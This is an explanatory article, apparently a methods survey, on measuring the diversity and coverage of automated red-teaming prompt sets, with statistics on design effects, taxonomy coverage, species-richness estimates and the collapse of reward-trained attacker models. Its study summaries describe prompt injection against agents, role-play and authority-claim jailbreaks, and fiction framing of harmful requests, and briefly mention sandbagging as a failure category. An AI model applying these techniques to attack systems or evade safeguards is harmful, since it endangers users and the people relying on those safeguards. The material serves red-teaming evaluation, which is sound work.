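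People wrote HarmBench, with some help from a model. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 combine the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary. Several of the researchers used the summary as a guide to write the behaviours by hand, and they went through the candidates several times to remove or change those with an innocent use. They modelled 200 of the final 510 behaviours on earlier datasets, including AdvBench, so this human-written set draws partly on machine-written text.

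The contrast suggests that models repeat themselves more than people do, but doesn't prove it. HarmBench's creators wanted a broad range of unique behaviours, while AdvBench's creators mainly needed many requests for testing an attack. More careful filtering could have removed AdvBench's duplicates, and careless people could also have written repetitive requests by hand. AdvBench's requests also came from a small 2023 model that was given five examples at a time. A fair test would give people and a current model the same instructions and apply the same filter to both sets of prompts.

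The number of independent writers may matter as much as whether they are human. In a random sample of real software tools, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* found near-duplicate descriptions within projects but none between projects at any threshold. One project naturally produces similar tools, such as one to list records and one to create them. By this reasoning, AdvBench is repetitive partly because a single model wrote nearly all of it from 50 seeds. Sets written by only a few people are repetitive too, as the crowdworkers' insult templates showed. A single attacker model can also become more repetitive as training rewards it for success.

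### How many independent prompts a set is worth

Near-duplicates make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a developer tests the restaurant's assistant with 500 prompts, made up of 100 groups of five paraphrases. If the assistant reveals the recipe in response to one paraphrase, it will probably do the same for the other four, so those results add little information.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of equal size m,

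design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here n is the number of prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. A correlation of 1 means the prompts in a group always succeed or fail together, and 0 means they do so no more often than unrelated prompts. With 500 prompts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The set therefore gives as much information as 500 / 4.2, or about 119, independent prompts.

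With a correlation as high as 0.8, and 30% of the attacks succeeding overall, two prompts from the same group get the same result about 92% of the time, compared with 58% for two unrelated prompts. The table gives the effective size of the same 500 prompts at other correlations, with the 95% margin of error around a success rate of 30%.

| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | Margin of error |
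|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 278 | ±5.4 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 167 | ±7.0 points |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 119 | ±8.2 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

As a rough illustration, if AdvBench's 520 items fell into 58 equal groups with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 70 independent prompts. The true correlation would depend on the target and the attack, so a developer has to estimate it from the results rather than from a text-similarity score.

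*FUSE* makes a simpler correction by counting each cluster as one query, which leaves 162 of the original 200. It concludes that confidence intervals based on 200 queries are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That factor is right if each cluster has the weight of one query in the average. If all 200 queries have equal weight, large clusters reduce the effective sample size more. The biggest clusters in *FUSE* have twelve, nine and seven queries, and if the queries in each cluster always got the same result, the 200 would give only about as much information as 82 independent queries. Counting each cluster once also raised the share of queries that Claude Opus 4.5 did not answer from 23.0% to 28.4%.

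### The redundancy factor

A set of successful attacks can also contain near-duplicates, in which case the target has fewer separate weaknesses than the number of attacks suggests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards, corrects for this when estimating the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Each candidate attack combines several techniques from a list of 67.

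The calculation first drops any technique that all the candidates use. The overlap ρ between two candidates is then the Jaccard similarity of their remaining techniques. If one combines role-play, translation and flattery, and another combines role-play, translation and false authority, they share two techniques out of four, an overlap of 0.5. Each candidate v also gets a weight w, the estimated probability that it would pass both a quick trial on eight requests and a full test on 103. The correction compares two effective sample sizes:

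N_ind = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵥ²

N_eff = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ

redundancy factor = N_ind / N_eff

N_ind is the effective number of successful candidates if none of them overlap, and N_eff is that number reduced for overlap. For ten equally successful candidates, the redundancy factor is 1 if they have nothing in common and 10 if their techniques are identical. Candidates with no chance of success have zero weight, so adding them doesn't change any of these values.

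Timm and colleagues multiply the estimated cost by this factor, so all else being equal, they estimate that a model with one weakness that turns up in ten versions is ten times as expensive to break as a model with ten separate weaknesses. They reason that an attacker has only one weakness to find in the first model.

With equal weights, groups of five, an overlap of 0.8 within groups and none between them, 500 candidates have an N_eff of about 119 and a redundancy factor of 4.2. These figures match the design effect calculation because the formula is the same, but ρ now measures shared techniques instead of correlated results. A reworded attack that uses the same techniques still counts as a complete overlap. The method works because FAR.AI built the candidates from a known list of techniques. If an attacker model had written the prompts freely, someone would have to label the techniques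 in them.

Using embedding similarities in the formula instead would give misleading results, because prompts on related subjects all resemble each other to some extent. If every pair among 100 prompts had a similarity of 0.5, N_eff would be just under 2, while the set's Vendi Score would be about 19.

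## How is coverage measured when the full range of failures is unknown?

Removing near-duplicates lets a developer count the separate attacks in a set, but the kinds of attack it lacks are hard to count because nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can fail. Researchers instead count the taxonomy categories in which an attack succeeds, check how many human-written prompts are close to a generated prompt, or use the rarest attacks in a set to estimate how many more kinds the generator would produce.

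### Counting taxonomy categories

The usual rule treats a category as covered once a single attack in it succeeds:

taxonomy coverage = categories with at least one success / all categories

One success in a category counts as much toward coverage as fifty, so a set can have full coverage and still be very uneven, like the restaurant set with 91 recipe requests.

*AutoPI* takes its categories from PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The version it uses has 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each test scenario, the attacker model first tries a stock attack and then writes one injection for every sub-technique. If those fail, it writes up to three variants of each, using a judge model's diagnosis of why the injection failed. It moves on to the next scenario after the first success.

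The main test of AutoPI used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. It compared AutoPI with PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies; Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker with reinforcement learning; and AutoDojo, in which a model repeatedly improves its injections. AutoPI's successful attacks covered 91% of the techniques, and no other method covered more than 65%.

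| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the stock attack only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | – | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |

The share of scenarios broken is compared at equal compute, but the coverage figures come from longer runs in which the competing methods had extra attempts. AutoDojo skips the benchmark's largest group of scenarios, so it has no comparable success rate. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep but used a third fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

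*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict between success and coverage within a single attack system. One component of the system explores new kinds of attack, and another exploits promising ones by repeating and extending them. A unique vulnerability is a combination of harmful consequence, injection method and hiding place for the injected text, such as a calendar entry, that succeeded in at least one test. The exploiting component alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests but found only 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the exploring component alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Together they succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. The set-up explains part of the gap, because the exploiting component on its own could only pursue candidates that the system had identified before testing began.

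Success rate and the number of unique vulnerabilities can also rank defences differently. On both benchmarks in the study, PI-Guard, a filter that detects injections, lowered ASPIRE's success rate more than a defence called MELON did. But MELON eliminated 18 of the 96 unique vulnerabilities, while PI-Guard eliminated 12.

### What a coverage percentage depends on

Measured coverage falls as the categories get finer. The same successful attacks from AutoPI's full sweep covered all six classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. Coverage depends just as much on which list is used. ASPIRE's attacks succeeded from all 27 places where an attacker could hide text and through 60 of the 61 tools that agents use to read content, but reached only 52 of the 90 tools that take actions, such as sending money.

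A set of prompts can also cover every item on several separate lists but miss many combinations of those items. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) organises attacks on personal AI assistants by nine risks, twelve strategies, two stages of attack and five kinds of file that an attacker can poison. Its benchmark of 330 cases includes every risk, every strategy and every kind of file. But the four lists allow 9 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 combinations, and 330 cases can cover at most 31% of them. Some combinations may make no sense, so covering all of them may not be the right goal.

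An empty category is hard to interpret because the target may resist that technique, the attacker may have used it badly, or nobody may have tried it. AutoPI had no success with 54 of the 132 sub-techniques, but a rival succeeded with three whole techniques that never worked for AutoPI. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, AutoPI tried just as wide a range of techniques but broke only six of 97 scenarios. Its coverage fell to nine techniques, partly because the researchers applied a stricter labelling rule for this target. A developer should therefore report both the share of categories attempted and the share with a success. ASPIRE's output includes a map that separates confirmed, partial, failed and untested combinations, and He and colleagues do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

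### When a model fills and grades its own taxonomy

When a model defines its own categories, covering them all means little, and the categories may also be unreliable. In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to list the categories for a safety benchmark, but the list had gaps and changed with each attempt. They instead merged the taxonomies of three published benchmarks into 265 subcategories. The new list depended less on the generator, but it was still tied to the prompts, because nearly half of the raw prompts came from existing benchmarks, including the same three. Language models then sorted the prompts into categories and wrote more for the categories that had few. The finished set of 23,446 prompts would therefore score well on its own taxonomy almost by construction.

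A detector can make the measurement circular too. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define coverage over k categories as

coverage = (number of categories j in which the highest Vⱼ exceeds τⱼ) / k

Vⱼ is the detector's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly a reply shows failure j, and τⱼ is a chosen threshold. The system reported full coverage of six categories, such as data theft and deliberate underperformance. But the search also used the detector's scores to choose which prompts to keep, so it could have favoured prompts whose replies the detector wrongly scored as failures. One high score is enough to count a category as covered, so even rare errors can inflate coverage. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success among 200 harmless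 replies is 87%.

*AutoPI* has the same problem, because its attacker writes from the taxonomy later used to measure its coverage. To reduce the circularity, three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack from its text alone, with the attacker's identity and intended technique hidden. A technique counted when at least two of the three labels agreed. The check mattered because only 73% of the successful injections from the sweep used the sub-technique the attacker intended.

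The researchers also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to fill a category. AutoPI's successes covered 31 techniques and PIMiner's covered 22, but with 98 successes from each, the averages were 22.9 and 20.4. Embedding diversity, which does not depend on the taxonomy, was about equal for the two attackers under one embedding model and higher for PIMiner under another. On the scenarios that the stock attack could not break, AutoPI scored higher under both. AutoPI's advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than in the raw counts.

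None of these checks can reveal techniques that PIAtlas lacks. The two researchers who built AutoPI also wrote PIAtlas, and they acknowledge that another taxonomy would give different coverage values.

### Comparing with a human reference set

A developer can avoid categories altogether by using a collection of human-written attacks as the reference. After turning every prompt into an embedding, the developer picks a radius r and calculates two shares:

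human prompts reached = human prompts with a generated prompt within r / all human prompts

generated prompts matched = generated prompts with a human prompt within r / all generated prompts

Suppose people have written 100 attacks on the restaurant's assistant, 30 of which ask for the soup recipe, and an attacker model writes 1,000 recipe requests. At a sensible radius, the generated set covers 30% of the human prompts, and every generated prompt has a human match. The attacker's messages are therefore realistic but narrow. If few generated prompts had a match, the unmatched ones might be nonsense or attacks that people had not thought of, and the developer would have to run them to find out which.

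Both shares rise with the radius. At a radius of 2, the maximum cosine distance, every prompt matches every other. A radius that suits one subject may also not suit another, because recipe requests lie closer together than, say, attempts at fraud.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh et al., 2020) describes four measures that set the radius from the data. The paper compares real and generated images, but the method works on any embeddings. Each item gets a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, so neighbourhoods are small where items are crowded and large where they are sparse. The definitions below use human prompts in place of real images.

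| Measure | Neighbourhoods around | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Human prompts | Share of generated prompts inside at least one neighbourhood |
| Density | Human prompts | Average number of neighbourhoods that contain a generated prompt, divided by k |
| Recall | Generated prompts | Share of human prompts inside at least one neighbourhood |
| Coverage | Human prompts | Share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated prompt |

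Recall and coverage are both meant to measure how much of the human set the generator reaches, but a generator can get high recall and low coverage by producing a few strange prompts that are far apart. For example, if embeddings are positions on a line, four human prompts might lie at 11, 12, 13 and 14, and two generated prompts at 0 and 25. With k = 1, each generated prompt's neighbourhood extends 25 units and contains all four human prompts, so recall is 100%. The human prompts' neighbourhoods extend only one unit and contain neither generated prompt, so coverage is 0%.

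Precision has the opposite weakness, since one unusual human prompt can have a huge neighbourhood. If there is a fifth human prompt at 50 and k = 2, ten attacker prompts written near 40 all fall inside the fifth prompt's neighbourhood, so precision is 100%. Density is only 0.5 because no other neighbourhood contains them.

Coverage has a ceiling that depends on k. If the human and generated prompts come from exactly the same source and the sets are large and equal in size, each of the k prompts nearest to a human prompt is equally likely to be human or generated. The neighbourhood contains no generated prompt only if all k are human, so

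expected coverage = 1 − 1/2ᵏ

When the two sets are the same size, a perfect generator scores only about 50% with k = 1 and about 97% with k = 5. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 items in each set. With 100 human prompts, 1,000 generated ones and k = 1, two identical sources would give an expected coverage of 91%. A developer could therefore raise coverage from 50% to 91% just by sampling more prompts from the same generator.

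Human red-teaming sets are often much smaller than 10,000 once a developer divides them by harm type. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) states that about 100 generated images per class are too few for robust estimates of this kind. Repetition in the human set can also distort the measurement. If a crowdworker used one template for 50 insults, each insult has a tiny neighbourhood, and a generated insult with the same meaning may fall outside all of them. A fixed radius would detect the match but count it 50 times. It makes sense to remove near-duplicates from the reference set before measuring coverage.

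The choice of embedding determines which prompts count as close. Most embeddings reflect a prompt's subject more than its attack technique. For its diversity check, *AutoPI* replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder and instructed one embedding model to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. Naeem and colleagues found that embeddings from a network trained on ordinary photographs behaved oddly on very different images, such as handwritten digits. Text embeddings may have similar problems with attacks written in code or invented markup.

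*Position* (2025) tested measures of this kind on simple cases with known answers, and all of them failed many of the tests. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes corrected versions in response to the claim in *Position* that "no metric is suitable for absolute evaluations". The safest use of these measures in red teaming is to compare generators against the same set of human attacks, with equal numbers of prompts and the same embedding model. A statement such as "this set covers 80% of human attacks" means little without those details.

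### Estimating what the generator has not yet produced

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of species from a limited sample. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces this problem through studies of Alpine plants, butterflies and the number of words Shakespeare knew. In red teaming, each cluster of similar successful prompts corresponds to a species.

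A discovery curve plots the number of clusters found against the number of successful prompts. It rises quickly at first and flattens as more of the new prompts fall into known clusters. Its shape depends on the order of the prompts, so researchers average over many random orders.

Rarefaction uses the same idea to compare sets of different sizes. It gives the number of clusters one would expect in a random sample of k prompts from a set of n:

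expected clusters = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

The sum runs over all clusters, nᵢ is the number of prompts in cluster i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. *AutoPI*'s comparison at 98 successes is in effect rarefaction, except that it counts techniques instead of clusters.

Suppose an attacker model writes 200 successful prompts against the restaurant's assistant, and they fall into 40 clusters. Eighteen clusters contain one prompt each, nine contain two each, and the other 13 contain the remaining 164. If those 13 are all large, a random sample of 100 of the prompts would cover about 29 clusters on average. A second attacker model whose 100 successful prompts fall into 32 clusters therefore has slightly better coverage for the same number of prompts, despite having fewer clusters in total.

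The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next successful prompt will belong to a new cluster. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) explains that I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. It needs only the number of clusters seen exactly once, f₁:

unseen probability ≈ f₁ / n = 18 / 200 = 9%

This works because a prompt drawn at random from the 200 has an 18/200 (9%) chance of being the only one in its cluster, in which case its cluster would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The standard error is about three percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. The 9% also applies only to successful prompts. If 30% of all prompts succeed, the chance that the next prompt of any kind reveals a new cluster is about 2.7%.

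The Chao1 estimate gives the total number of clusters, using f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

total clusters ≥ observed clusters + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 18² / (2 × 9) = 58

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes the Chao estimate as a lower bound. The generator could have hundreds of extremely rare clusters that a sample of 200 prompts would give little evidence of. The estimate of 58 comes from a sample, so the true total could also be a little lower.

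A third formula, Good–Toulmin, predicts how many new clusters a further batch would reveal. If the batch is t times the size of the original sample,

new clusters ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

For another 50 successful prompts, t is 0.25 and the estimate is about four new clusters. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. For another 600 prompts, the first two terms are +54 and −81, and later terms can be even larger in either direction.

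All these estimates depend on the rarest clusters, where clustering errors have the largest effect. Suppose six of the 18 prompts that are alone in their clusters are really rewordings of attacks in the large clusters. The number of clusters would fall to 34, the unseen probability to 6% and the Chao1 estimate to 42. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) therefore clusters model outputs at two levels of detail. At the coarser level, the estimated totals ranged from about 191 on one task to about 550 on another.

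### Why a narrow generator can look complete

The 9% and the 58 clusters predict what the same generator would find with more sampling, but they don't account for failures that its prompts would never trigger. If an attacker model never writes in French, the count of single-prompt clusters won't reveal that the assistant gives away the recipe in French.

The estimates can make a generator that repeats itself look as if it has found everything. An attacker that sends one successful message 200 times has one cluster and no singles, so its estimated unseen probability is 0% and its discovery curve is flat. In *AutoPI*, the successes from a run that only rewrote the stock attack covered 20 techniques by the hundredth attempt per scenario and no more after that, although the run continued to 601 attempts. A full sweep of the same target reached 24 techniques by attempt 100 and 31 by attempt 529.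 A developer who saw only the first curve might have concluded that the search was finished.

Software testers face this limit in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) shows that if fuzzing has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that one remains undiscovered "in the fuzzer's search space". *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this chance residual risk. It does not include errors outside the search space.

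The formulas also assume that each prompt is an independent draw from an unchanging source. Plain sampling from an attacker model roughly meets this assumption. An attacker that learns from the target's replies or gets a bonus for novelty changes while generating prompts, and shuffling the prompts afterwards does not make them independent.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply the same reasoning to tasks drawn from real use. They estimate the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. A developer who keeps checking an ordinary estimate and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop too early by luck. To avoid this, they imagine a gambler who bets that the probability has fallen below some level. The gambler gains when a session contains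 no new kind of failure and loses when it does. Once the winnings reach 20 times the original stake, the developer can accept the lower level with 95% confidence, however often they have checked.

They tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had identified failures that fell into 538 clusters. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Its upper bound on that chance held from start to finish in 97.3% of the simulated test runs. The bound does not take the severity of failures into account.

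Their definition of "new" would suit red teaming well. A developer can count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. Two messages that get the soup recipe then count as the same failure if one fix stops both, even if they are worded differently.

The guarantee is harder to apply to an attacker model's prompts. Li and colleagues allow testers to sample some tasks more often than users would, provided that the testers know how much more often and correct for it. Nobody knows how much more or less often an attacker model writes each kind of message than customers or real attackers do. If the model never writes a kind of message that they send, no correction can make up for it.

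## Why do language models write the same attacks repeatedly?

An attacker model can keep writing the same few attacks, or never write some kinds at all, for three main reasons. Its ordinary training may have made a few answers much more likely than the rest. Further training that rewards successful attacks may have pushed it towards whatever works best. Or it may refuse to write certain attacks. A developer needs to know which is happening, because sampling more prompts can turn up a rare attack but not one the model always refuses to write.

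### Narrowing from ordinary training

Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They then fine-tune it on example answers and usually add preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the model learns to write more like the preferred ones.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to the people who compare the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters with this tendency, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, will favour a conventional answer over an unusual one that is just as good, and the model will learn to do the same.

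The test in *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then checked whether the answer that a base model found more likely also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Their model of the score is

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p₀(y)

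where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing answer y. If raters had no taste for typical text, α would be about 0. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal quality, though. A likely answer may also be a clearer one, so α could include some real quality as well as bias.

Training can amplify even a mild preference. When a developer trains a model on this reward with the usual penalty for drifting away from the base model, the best possible result is

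p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the strength of the penalty. Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters. Suppose a base model would use role-play in 70% of its requests for the soup recipe and a translation exercise in 30%, and both are equally good. With γ = 2, the role-play share rises to 84%. With γ = 5, it rises to 99%.

Fine-tuning on example answers, like preference training, can make a model's outputs less diverse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages of training. Think lost its diversity mainly during fine-tuning, and Instruct mainly during preference training.

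Particular training examples can also cause repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study of model-written stories that traced a recurring pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. An attacker model could learn to overuse a pretext in the same way.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied text than the text they are meant to imitate. A developer therefore has to measure a generator's diversity instead of assuming that it is low.

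### Repeated instructions and sampling settings

A developer who wants 20,000 prompts often sends the model the same instruction thousands of times. Unless the instruction includes earlier results, the model has no information about what it has already written. Each call samples from the same distribution, so the model writes the most likely attacks repeatedly.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of repetition with 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each model and averaged the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

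Sampling settings affect how varied a model's output is. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, and top-p sampling at 0.9. Top-p sampling at 0.9 adds up the probabilities of the possible next words, starting with the most likely, and discards the remaining words once the total reaches 90%. If an attacker model would otherwise start 91% of its messages with "imagine", this setting makes it start all of them that way.

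They also tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards any word whose probability is too far below that of the most likely word. This produced fewer extreme repeats, but 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Raising the temperature further tends to make the text incoherent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers make the problem look larger than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so their embeddings are close even if the ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% were above the 0.8 threshold. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected were above it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so their data don't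 show how much people would repeat each other.

Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that contained a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity, so the models can still produce unusual answers, and the original prompt is part of the reason they rarely do.

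Swapping one attacker model for another may add less variety than a developer expects. Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models, and two models from the same company once produced an identical motto for a social media page. The researchers suggest that the models may have been trained on the same data or on each other's output, but they couldn't check because companies keep that data private. The objection about shared topics and formats applies to these figures too.

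All of these studies used ordinary requests, not red-teaming prompts. The closest evidence from red teaming is the heavy repetition in AdvBench. One model wrote most of its prompts from nearly the same instruction.

### What a reward for success does

Reinforcement learning narrows an attacker's range of messages in a different way. If one message gets the soup recipe 60% of the time and another gets it 59% of the time, an attacker that maximises its success rate should always send the first, although both reveal a weakness. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and shows that it is unavoidable when training maximises reward alone.

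Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities p have moved from the base model's probabilities p₀. The training objective becomes

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

where x is a prompt and r(x) is its reward, such as its chance of success. To find the best p, one sets the derivative for each prompt to zero, with a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

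r(x) − β log [p(x) / p₀(x)] − β − λ = 0

Rearranging gives log [p(x) / p₀(x)] = r(x)/β plus a constant, and so

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all prompts x. The trained model's probability of writing a prompt is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the prompt's reward.

Suppose 90% of a base model's prompts ask for the recipe directly and succeed 10% of the time, while the other 10% use role-play and succeed 60% of the time. At β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × exp(0.1) = 0.995 for direct requests and 0.1 × exp(0.6) = 0.182 for role-play, so role-play rises to about 15% of prompts. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × exp(1) = 2.45 and 0.1 × exp(6) = 40.3, so role-play rises to 94% of prompts.

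| Penalty strength β | Role-play share | Overall success rate | Effective number of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 15% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 1.54 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 29% | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 57% | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 99.96% | 60% | 1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, role-play becomes more common. Diversity rises until role-play is as common as direct requests, then falls as role-play replaces them. The success rate rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only that rate would see steady improvement while direct requests disappear.

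Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best p gives every prompt some probability as long as the base model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. This is formally true, but at β = 0.05 the attacker would make a direct request only once in about 2,450 prompts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical account, in which maximising average reward creates pressure to collapse and the penalty only counters that pressure, so a developer has to tune the penalty carefully.

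The penalty can also preserve narrowness that was already in the starting model. If direct requests and role-play both succeed 60% of the time, the exponential factors are equal, so the 90-to-10 split stays the same at every value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that such collapse is built into the objective. In the revised version, they identify two common settings, weak penalties and equal rewards, in which even the best possible model is concentrated on a few outputs, so better optimisation would not help.

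Reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model this much in practice. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity, with a median of 94%. But on school maths problems, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity, as probability moved to the dominant correct method. Attack writing may be closer to the maths case, because its reward is also a simple check of success.

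### Collapsed attackers

Researchers saw collapse early in automated red teaming. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-2 model to write prompts that would make a larger one produce toxic text, and rewarded it for both success and variety. Without the reward for variety, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none drew a toxic reply. In a second experiment, on false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. Some collapse remained even with the reward for variety.

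The prompts made of "would" and "you" don't fit the formula, which predicts collapse onto attacks that work. The formula describes the best possible model, but a training run can get stuck long before reaching it.

More recent attackers collapse onto attacks that do work. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method, the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and training compares each attack's reward with the group's average:

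advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four attacks in a group of sixteen succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the successful attacks and less likely to write the failed ones. Four successes that use the same story get the same advantage as four that use different techniques, so the calculation doesn't reward variety.

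Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen attacker with 14 billion parameters against GPT-4.1 and then sampled eight attacks for each test request. Nearly all the attacks they show present the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. About 84% succeeded.

They tried to restore variety by making the attacker's choice of words more random. A bonus for randomness increased the mean cosine distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the success rate to 73%. The attacker wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses instead of novels, but every attack still put the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. Another method kept the randomness stable during training, but the attacker still wrote about novels.

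The attacks therefore narrowed in technique, which random wording barely affects. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, among other remedies. But their comparison of diversity leaves out the untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety the training removed.

### How much diversity training removes

In November 2026, a follow-up at Microsoft, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), supplied the missing baseline. Tava trained a Qwen attacker of the same size against Phi-4-mini, a small open model that was also learning to resist. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker was updated twice and the target once. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 AdvBench requests and was rewarded only for success, as judged by a classifier. Its instructions let it choose the attack technique.

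After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other AdvBench requests. Tava calculated the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks on each request and compared the total with the same attacker's total before training:

diversity retention = sum of mean distances after training / sum of mean distances before training

A retention of 1 means the spread is unchanged, and 0.75 means a quarter of it is gone. Before training began, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if the retention and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacks still worked and stayed valid.

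All three runs met the criterion after the twelfth round.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Diversity retention, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success on the first attempt | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Near-duplicate share | 4.5% → 21.2% | 3.0% → 19.2% | 0% → 13.0% |
| Hypothetical framing, share of successes at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

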